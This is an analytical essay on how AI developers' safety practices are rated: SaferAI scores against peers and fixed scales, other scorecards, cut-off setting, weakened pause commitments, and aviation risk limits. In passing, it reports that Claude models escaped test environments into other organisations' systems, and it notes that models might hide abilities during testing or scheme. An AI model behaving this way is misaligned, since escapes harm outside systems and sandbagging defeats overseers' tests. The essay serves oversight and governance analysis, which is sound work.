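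A fixed standard can also show when a company weakens its commitments. In February 2025, xAI's framework promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The August version dropped that promise and said only that xAI "may" show such experts fuller versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was a substantial speedup in AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version left out the example and the dates. SaferAI lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria. A ranking would have reflected these changes only if another company had overtaken xAI or Google DeepMind.

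### The same scores on a curve

The table below shows how an industry-relative rater might convert SaferAI's scores into ratings. The middle columns show the scores rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 10, along with the matching MSCI letter ratings. The last two columns show the same after adding a hypothetical thirteenth company that has no framework and therefore scores 0%.

| Company | SaferAI score | Rescaled | Letter | Rescaled with a 0% company | Letter |
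|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 10.0 | AAA | 10.0 | AAA |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9.6 | AAA | 9.7 | AAA |
| G42 | 24% | 6.2 | A | 7.1 | A |
| Meta | 21% | 5.0 | BBB | 6.2 | A |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4.6 | BBB | 5.9 | A |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3.8 | BB | 5.3 | BBB |
| Amazon | 18% | 3.8 | BB | 5.3 | BBB |
| xAI | 16% | 3.1 | BB | 4.7 | BBB |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3.1 | BB | 4.7 | BBB |
| Magic | 11% | 1.2 | CCC | 3.2 | BB |
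| Naver | 10% | 0.8 | CCC | 2.9 | BB |
| Cohere | 8% | 0.0 | CCC | 2.4 | B |

Anthropic gets an AAA for a framework that earned about a third of the available marks. The median company, at 18%, gets a BB, which MSCI calls average. If all twelve companies had promised less and their scores had halved, the letters in the fourth column would not change.

Adding the thirteenth company raises nine of the twelve letter grades, although no company's framework has changed. SaferAI's study left out real companies like this one. Six, including Mistral, had made the promise in Seoul but had not published a framework at the time of the study, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the promise. On SaferAI's own scale, leaving them out affects the median but no company's score.

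This is only an illustration, because MSCI sets its ranges differently and wouldn't be quite so generous. If one divides SaferAI's percentages by ten and applies MSCI's lower limit of 6 for an industry's maximum, the range runs from 0.8 to 6, and Anthropic gets

10 × (3.4 − 0.8) / (6 − 0.8) = 5.0

That is a BBB, so the best company in the industry would count as average. The limit helps only while the whole industry is weak, because once one company's score reached 60%, it would get a 10 again.

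### What copying everyone's best practice would achieve

SaferAI calls the 54% the "peer ceiling". The researchers calculated it by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. Suppose there were two companies and two equally weighted criteria. Company A scores 75% and 10%, an average of 42.5%, while Company B scores 10% and 25%, an average of 17.5%. The peer ceiling uses A's 75% and B's 25%, which gives 50%. This is higher than either company's average because each company does better than the other on one criterion, so each could learn from the other.

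| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The median company could triple its score without inventing anything, which makes it harder to argue that SaferAI is simply asking for the impossible. But a company that did all of this would still be little more than halfway up the scale. On some criteria there is almost nothing to copy. All twelve companies got 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. (MSCI's formula would break down on that criterion, since it would have to divide zero by zero.)

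The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance. The Emirati company G42 is the only developer with a dedicated risk committee of senior managers, and Anthropic is the only one with a clear equivalent of an executive risk officer. Banks, airlines and nuclear power stations have long had such arrangements, so other developers could probably introduce them without new research.

Risk analysis has the lowest top score, and SaferAI suggests that methods for it may not exist yet. Methods may also be missing for preventing loss of control of a model, where the median score was 6% and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. If so, these low scores call for a different response from those that reflect a failure to adopt existing practices. A regulator could require companies to set up risk committees now, but it can't require a technique that nobody has invented, though it could still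 refuse to let a company build something that needs that technique.

The peer ceiling would be a poor standard because it is itself peer-relative. Against this ceiling, Anthropic would score 63% (34 / 54), and OpenAI would score 72% for risk analysis. A company that wrote down everything its peers do would score 100%, however little that was. Adding companies to the study can raise the ceiling but never lower it.

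The ceiling may also be a little too high as an estimate of what is achievable now. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five developers with the most capable models. SaferAI notes that companies outside that group may be under less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. Practices that work at one company may also not work at another.

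### Promises, conduct and the meaning of 34%

SaferAI scores what companies have committed to in writing. A developer with good safety practices and a vague framework will score lower than one with a detailed framework that it ignores. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The researchers defend their choice by arguing that outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. That is a good reason to score frameworks, but the resulting scores don't measure how safely a company behaves.

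They also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company that sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities gets credit even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place calls for some caution. The scores aren't necessarily biased, and readers can check them against the published reasons. But a company that had the rater's help with its framework has an advantage over the others, even if the rater scores everyone fairly.

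The researchers call their standard "aspirational" and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study sets no pass mark, so 34% is not a failing grade. SaferAI's earlier ratings, which ran up to 5, came closer to having one. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* counted anything above 4 as strong, and no company was near that. The newer percentages allow finer comparisons over time, but readers have to decide for themselves what score is enough.

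The scores are also dated. SaferAI gave 34% to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development even if competitors carry on, and last updated the policy on 26 May 2026.

### Why Meta does well on one scorecard and badly on another

In SaferAI's study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind also scored 20%, but Meta scored 5%. Neither rater scores companies relative to their peers, so that can't explain the difference in Meta's scores.

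*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced the current version of the site in May 2025. The scorecard covers what companies do as well as what they promise. In the safety research category, a company gets credit for publishing its own work and for helping outside researchers, for instance by giving them deeper access to its models. Other categories cover testing for dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse, protecting models from theft and preparing for models that might scheme against their developers.

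Meta's framework is better than its record on these matters suggests. It sets out concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, and SaferAI gave Meta the highest score of the twelve companies for this kind of analysis. The framework also commits to more detailed monitoring of models after release. Google DeepMind's framework has more phrases that let the company decide later, such as that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch credits DeepMind for work that SaferAI's study leaves out.

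The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this explanation. In the summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind was only one step ahead of Meta on safety frameworks but well ahead on information sharing. The two companies look more alike when a rater reads only their frameworks than when it also considers other things.

SaferAI's own results changed in the same direction when it narrowed its scope. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported in July that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. Some of Meta's rise probably comes from the change in scope, because the 2024 round counted every public document, including research papers, while the later one counted only frameworks. Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis. Google DeepMind correctly complained at the time that the ratings left out some of its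 safety work, but they left out other developers' work too.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study is too small to mean much. The gap, calculated from the four group scores, is about three-quarters of a percentage point. DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, 27% to Meta's 20%, and would be narrowly ahead if that group made up a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the other three sharing the rest equally.

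### What would 100% mean on AI Lab Watch?

AI Lab Watch scores AI companies against what its author, Stein-Perlman, thinks they should do. On security, for example, he wrote that companies should prepare to protect their models, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. This standard is clearly absolute, since it depends on the attacker and not on other developers. Among the seven companies, the highest score was 5% on security, 8% on preparing for scheming models, and 70% on safety research.

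The scorecard's scores and weights are less well founded than its standard. Stein-Perlman called them largely judgment calls and endorsed "the words more than the numbers." When the scorecard came out, one reader asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but got no answer.

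For any absolute scale, it is fair to ask what a company has done to get a given score. SaferAI answers this in writing for each criterion, though vaguely. On AI Lab Watch, readers can click through to the reasons behind a score, which may be enough to judge a single criterion, but it is hard to say what a company with 20% overall has achieved. One of the site's designers defended the numbers, saying they help readers find the interesting parts, usually where scores vary most between companies or are unusually high or low. This helps readers navigate the site, but those who follow only the differences could miss a moderate weakness that every company shares.

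Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores say little about the companies today.

### A transparency standard that moved

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models and how they build them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) presents the third edition, which gives a company one point or none on each of 100 indicators. For example, one point requires a company to disclose the name of the program it uses to collect text from websites and how website owners can opt out. Meta disclosed both, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

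Yes-or-no conditions leave less room for judgment than letter grades, and a score of 100 would clearly mean complete disclosure. It would not show that a company is safe, because a company could get a point for describing a practice that most experts would consider reckless.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. IBM's score makes it hard to dismiss the index's standard as unattainable, whereas no company has come close to meeting SaferAI's. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so scored much higher than the rest. Developers of popular chatbots may feel they have more to lose by disclosing.

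The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of this may be a real decline in openness, but the index's creators had also changed the indicators for the first time. They added some new indicators and required more useful information to earn the same point on others, so a company that disclosed exactly what it had the year before could have lost points. Stanford University (2025) mentions the change alongside the fall, but gives the new average as 40.

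There are some clues to how much of the fall is real. Of the nine companies in both editions, IBM and Writer improved despite the stricter indicators, while Mistral lost 37 points, Meta lost 29, and four others lost fewer than 10. Companies also cooperated less. All nine prepared reports for the index in 2024, but Mistral and Anthropic did not in 2025, so the index's team collected their information itself. These clues don't cleanly separate a real decline from the effect of the stricter indicators. The team could do that by scoring one year's disclosures under both sets of indicators.

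A rater sometimes has good reason to raise a standard, for example because an old indicator no longer measures anything useful. But if raters raise it whenever too many companies pass, the standard still follows the industry, though more slowly than it would with grading on a curve. A company would have to keep improving to keep its score, as it would under MSCI's method.

### Grades set by other models

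AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models instead of companies. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how a model responds to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and measures the share of responses that break the benchmark's rules. A model gets the top grade, "Excellent", if that share is below a fixed limit of 0.1%.

The other four grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons built from existing open-weight models that did relatively well:

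| Grade | Rule-breaking responses compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its responses and a new model does so in 1.6%. The new model has 0.8 times as many violations as the reference and gets a "Good". If MLCommons later switched to a safer reference with a violation rate of 0.5%, the same model would have 3.2 times as many violations as the new reference and get a "Poor".

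This is close to norm-referenced measurement, with the reference system as the norm group. As long as MLCommons keeps the same reference, a model's grade doesn't fall when its competitors improve, so the scale works like an absolute one. But a "Good" means only that the model is about as safe as some others were at the time. Readers need the reference's actual violation rate to judge whether that is safe enough. No model got an "Excellent" when the benchmark came out.

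The table compares the four scorecards. For AI Lab Watch it gives category scores.

| Scorecard | Object | Reference | Scale | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Commitments in safety frameworks | Risk management in other high-risk industries | 0 to 100% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' actions and preparations against catastrophic risks | What its author thinks companies should do | 0 to 100% | 70% on safety research, 8% on scheming |
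| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure | 100 written conditions, revised in 2025 | 0 to 100 points | 95 (IBM) |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Models' responses to hazardous prompts | A fixed limit for the top grade, other models for the rest | Poor to Excellent | Very Good |

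## Setting a benchmark of required safety practice

SaferAI scores developers on a fixed scale but doesn't say which score is good enough. To judge whether a developer's practices are acceptable, a rater needs a cut-off score and requirements that don't simply copy what the rated companies already do. The rater also has to decide how to treat a promise that a developer will keep only if its competitors keep a similar one. Several of the biggest developers have moved towards such promises, so a rater who accepts their policies as written can end up measuring companies against each other again.

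### Laws that mostly ask for a document

A law can require a certain level of safety, or it can only require a company to write down what it does. A law is of the second kind if a reckless developer could comply by honestly describing its recklessness.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mostly holds large developers to safety standards they write themselves. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a SaferAI study of twelve frameworks by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, adds that California can fine a developer up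 to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as one. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but a company can easily comply with a weak one.

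Developers who sign the EU's code of practice commit to a little more. They must sort each major risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They also agree not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves where each tier starts and whether the risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

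A rater can still use these laws as a minimum standard that doesn't change with competitors' behaviour. The word "measurable" is also useful because it excludes thresholds such as "severe uplift".

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the accord asks for:

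1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Under the accord, the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

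The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum standards, which would not give a rater a common benchmark. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. Those could be strict, but a rater who adopted them would be grading companies against standards that the same companies had set and could lower together.

One sentence in the accord does set a level, which is that companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This is demanding, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed testing incidents of roughly this kind before they signed. Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems four times. A rater could require no such incidents in the past year, but would also need an auditor to look for undisclosed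 ones, because otherwise the requirement would reward companies for not disclosing incidents.

### Practice in other dangerous industries

SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which combines practice in other high-risk industries with what AI developers already do. The most useful part for a rater is a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. The developer commits in advance to a rule that connects them:

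if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, or the developer pauses

For example, a framework could say that once a model can break into a well-protected company network without human help, the company will release it only if expert testers try for 500 hours (an invented figure) to get the planned release version to help with a break-in, and fail. Outsiders could check a promise like this, and it doesn't mention any competitor.

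The developer should also have to show why meeting the second threshold keeps the danger within its risk tolerance, the largest probability and severity of harm it accepts. The proposal asks developers to state this tolerance, but the rater still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Safety practice from other industries may not transfer to AI. Airlines and nuclear plant operators learned much of theirs from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters could be global or irreversible, so AI developers may not get to learn that way. An AI model might also hide its abilities during testing, a problem that doesn't arise with reactors. Both points suggest that AI developers need stricter precautions than other industries, but they also mean that no one can simply copy a nuclear regulator's thresholds. Arrangements such as risk committees and internal audit are easier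 to adopt.

A benchmark could also come from a developer's own advice to the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it thinks every leading developer should do in another. For instance, the second column says that once AI can replace a top research team, a developer should provide a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. The argument has to cover risks from customers, state-backed thieves and the company's own staff, including its chief executive. A rater could apply this column to every developer, including Anthropic. Anthropic would find it difficult to call the standard unreasonable, though it says it can't commit to meeting the standard alone. But "strong argument" is vague. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and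 would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

| Source | What it asks for | Does it set a level of safety? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar framework and fast incident reports | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Not through the audits themselves | Audits start in 2028 |
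| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers, outside evaluation with exceptions | Partly, but developers choose the tiers | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| White House accord | Controls, internal checks, an auditor and board oversight | Only on unintended hacking | Voluntary, first deadlines 31 December |
| Campos and colleagues | Paired thresholds, a stated risk tolerance, independent oversight | Partly, but developers choose the tolerance | A proposal without legal force |
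| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Strong arguments that catastrophic risk is low | Yes, but vaguely | Not binding on anyone, including Anthropic |

None of these gives a rater a finished benchmark. Most of them list what a developer should address, and the rater has to decide how well the developer must address it. The next table uses invented levels to show how this might work.

| The source asks a developer to | The rater's benchmark requires that |
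|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | The auditor publishes its own conclusions every year, and the company can remove only trade secrets and security details |
| Describe its capability thresholds | Each threshold is a test result that another laboratory could reproduce |
| Set up a board committee | The committee can stop a release without the chief executive's consent |

A rater could apply the right-hand column to a developer with no competitors, but couldn't apply a requirement like "hires as many auditors as the industry leader".

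### Choosing a cut-off score

A developer will usually meet some of the requirements and miss others, so the rater needs to decide how much is enough. Examiners have the same problem, such as when a medical board decides how many questions a new doctor may get wrong. A common solution is the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert imagines a candidate who is only just acceptable and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the score the expert expects the candidate to get, and the average of the experts' expected scores is the cut-off.

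A rater of AI developers could adapt it like this:

1. Recruit a panel of experts who don't work for the rated companies.
2. Agree on a description of a barely acceptable developer. The panel might say that it would trust this developer to release a model next month, but with no room for further cuts.
3. Have each expert estimate, separately and for each criterion, what this developer would score.
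4. Average each expert's estimates over the criteria, using the same weights as the rating, and then average over the experts.

Suppose there are three equally weighted criteria. One expert thinks a barely acceptable developer would score 90% on outside testing, 75% on having an independent risk committee, and 45% on preventing loss of control, for which methods are still immature. This expert's estimate is (90 + 75 + 45) / 3 = 70%. If the five experts on the panel arrive at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, the cut-off is

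(60 + 65 + 70 + 75 + 80) / 5 = 70%

If the panel had made these estimates for SaferAI's criteria, every developer would fail. Anthropic has the highest score, 34%, which is less than half the 70% cut-off. The peer ceiling of 54% is 16 points below the cut-off and would fail even by the most lenient expert's estimates.

The experts' disagreement gives a rough idea of how far to trust the cut-off. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the standard error of the average is 7.9 / √5, or about 3.5 points. Another panel of similar experts could easily set the cut-off a few points higher or lower, but would be unlikely to set it as low as 54%. However, a panel of five people from the developers' own safety teams might average 45%, and a company that copied everyone's best practice would then pass comfortably.

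### Is such a bar arbitrary or out of reach?

Glass thought that cut-offs could only be set arbitrarily, and would probably have objected to the Angoff method because its experts are still guessing about a hypothetical developer. But the method does address one of Glass's complaints, that a flat requirement of 80% ignores how hard the items are. The Angoff panel considers each item and can require less on the hard ones.

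The exact cut-off often doesn't matter. On SaferAI's scores, no company passes any cut-off above 34%, so people who disagree about whether it should be 60% or 80% still reach the same verdict. A rater can show this by publishing every expert's estimate of the cut-off and the verdicts under the lowest and highest estimates. A cut-off is also unavoidable, because a government that lets a company release a model has decided that its safety is good enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a number.

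An absolute standard can become partly peer-relative if the panel setting it sees how developers scored. Examiners often show the panel how real candidates did and let the experts revise their estimates. This is sensible for a medical exam, because experts tend to forget how hard questions are for beginners. But an expert who learns that the best AI developer scored 34% may feel that a 70% cut-off is unfair and move to 50%, and the industry's weakness would then lower the standard. The rater could show the panel the scores only after a first round and publish the results of both rounds, so that readers can see how much developers' scores influenced the cut-off.

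Developers could also object that nobody can reach 70%. That is a problem if the rating is meant to motivate them, because a rater who fails everyone, like an investor who refuses to own any oil company, gives nobody a reason to improve. So it makes sense to publish the score along with the verdict, to show when a developer has improved from 20% to 50% even if it still fails.

But the objection has little force if the question is whether a model is safe enough to release. A drug company can't demand approval on the grounds that no other company's drug is safe either. If some of the required practices don't exist yet, that is a reason to wait or to do something less dangerous in the meantime. The developers reply that waiting doesn't help if their competitors don't wait, and they have begun to write this into their safety frameworks.

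### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". But Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce its models' "absolute risk levels" to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and says it can no longer promise this.

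An appendix to the policy now sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
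| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that theirs are safe | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor that is careless, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but neither statement commits it to pausing. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough evidence to tell whether one of the table's situations applies. It says it will then use its best judgment, which leaves outsiders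 with little to hold it to.

Some commitments in the policy don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it will keep or improve its current protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

OpenAI has had a clause about competitors since April 2025, when it announced its updated Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In a separate document on legal requirements published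 in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded a firmer commitment from Meta in December 2025, which was to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. At that time, eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of all four companies, had some condition for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Raters therefore have to date every score, because a company may weaken or withdraw the promise behind it within a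 few months.

### Thresholds that move with other companies' models

A framework can also depend on competitors through the way it defines danger. Most developers ask how much their model helps someone do harm beyond what that person could do without it, and the answer depends on which other tools, including competitors' models, the person is assumed to have. Some baselines are fixed, so they don't change when competitors release new models. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

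The criterion in Meta's framework, as METR quoted it, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the definition gave no baseline date. Suppose a new model makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed with a weapon as the tools of 2021 did, and a competitor has already released a model that makes success nine times as likely. The new model makes success only 10 / 9, or about 1.1, times as likely as the competitor's does, so one could argue that it doesn't uniquely enable anything. If every developer reasoned like this, each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them crossing a threshold.

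The EU's code also lets developers skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable "safe reference model". This is less worrying than a comparison with the whole market, since the reference is one particular model. It resembles the way AILuminate sets its grades and has the same weakness, which is that the result depends on how safe the reference model is. A rater can require every threshold to name a fixed baseline.

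### Why developers don't want to stop alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he does want development to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

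This argument has some merit. A promise won't protect people for long if keeping it puts the company out of business, and a promise the company would break under pressure is worth even less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models, but still prefers a company that openly withdraws a commitment to one that quietly breaks it. Conditional promises can also raise standards. If Anthropic's competitors became very careful, its second commitment would oblige it to keep up with them.

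On the other hand, any developer can make this argument, believing that it is the careful one and that the others will carry on regardless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the new conditions a "moving goalpost". The institute also looked at recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind in support of a possible pause. In each case, the support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies commits to going first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end the pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk relative to competitors could end up weakening their standards together.

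In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C each test new models for 12 weeks before release. A and B have a clause that lets them relax this testing if a competitor does, as long as they stay more careful than that competitor. A rater considers 10 weeks the minimum.

| Step | A | B | C | Who meets the 10-week minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | All three |
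| 1. C cuts its testing to catch up | 12 | 12 | 6 | A and B |
| 2. B uses its clause | 12 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 3. A uses its clause | 8 | 7 | 6 | Nobody |

A and B never broke a promise. A would rise from a three-way tie to sole first place in a peer-relative rating, even though it cut its testing by a third. C, now only a week behind B, may feel free to cut again.

OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, and it might. But the company makes that assessment itself while under pressure to relax its requirements. Each adjustment can also look harmless compared with the risk a competitor has already created, even if the adjustments together are harmful.

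There is recent evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least a little. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company also plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). Six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required, but a rater should still give credit for the delay as conduct. It gives outsiders less evidence of what Anthropic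 will do next time.

### Scoring a conditional promise

Suppose a rater thinks a developer's safeguards would deserve 80% if its competitors kept theirs, but only 30% if they didn't. It is tempting to weigh the two by how likely they are. With a one-in-four chance that competitors behave, the developer would get

30 + 0.25 × (80 − 30) = 42.5%

But then the developer's score would change whenever competitors' behaviour made the rater more or less optimistic, and the rating would be peer-relative again. It is better to score what the developer has promised to do if every competitor behaves badly, here 30%. The rater can still mention the 80% in the text.

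For a single promise, such as keeping a safeguard or pausing when it fails, a simple scale could look like this:

| Score | What the developer has promised |
|---|---|
| 100% | To do it whatever competitors do |
| 50% | To do it unless competitors don't, but never to go below a stated level that doesn't depend on them, and an outsider has to confirm that the exception applies |
| 25% | To do it unless competitors don't, and to announce any change, but the developer decides when the exception applies and the minimum depends on competitors |
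| 0% | Nothing, or only to do it once competitors are careful or far behind |

OpenAI's clause would get 25%. Anthropic's commitments to delay would get 0%, because they don't apply when a careless competitor is close behind. Its promise to maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons could get 100%, so the rater should score each promise separately. Meta's old promise to stop development would have got 100% for its wording, but the rater would have had to mark down the "uniquely enable" threshold that triggered it.

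This may seem to punish honesty. Anthropic admits that it can't commit to acting alone, while another company could promise to stop no matter what and drop the promise when keeping it became expensive. A rater can reduce this problem by also considering how easily a company can change its policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes, but the company can publish them as late as the day they take effect. The rater could give at most 50% to any promise that a developer can withdraw without, say, 90 days' public notice. Anthropic's weapons promise and Meta's old pledge would then probably both drop to 50%, and an unconditional promise that is easy to withdraw would lose much of its advantage over an honest conditional one.

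A 0% for pausing also doesn't mean that a developer made the wrong decision. Someone could agree with Anthropic that pausing while others continue would make the world less safe and still want a rating to show that no developer has promised to pause. Anthropic's own policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks would keep the risk low, listing them in different columns.

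## Setting limits on risk, harm and what a developer may build

A developer could meet every requirement in a benchmark of safety practices and still be too dangerous, because the practices may not reduce the risk enough. A rater can also judge the danger more directly, by limiting the risk a developer may run, counting the harm it has already done, or ruling out certain projects however carefully the developer carries them out. These standards can stay the same when competitors get better or worse. The limit on risk is the hardest to check, although it looks the most rigorous.

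### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

A risk limit pairs the severity of an outcome with the highest probability that a regulator or company will accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a lower probability the worse the outcome. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these figures for failures in the systems of large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
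|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure applies to each way an aircraft can fail, so the total risk is higher. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or one in a billion flight hours.

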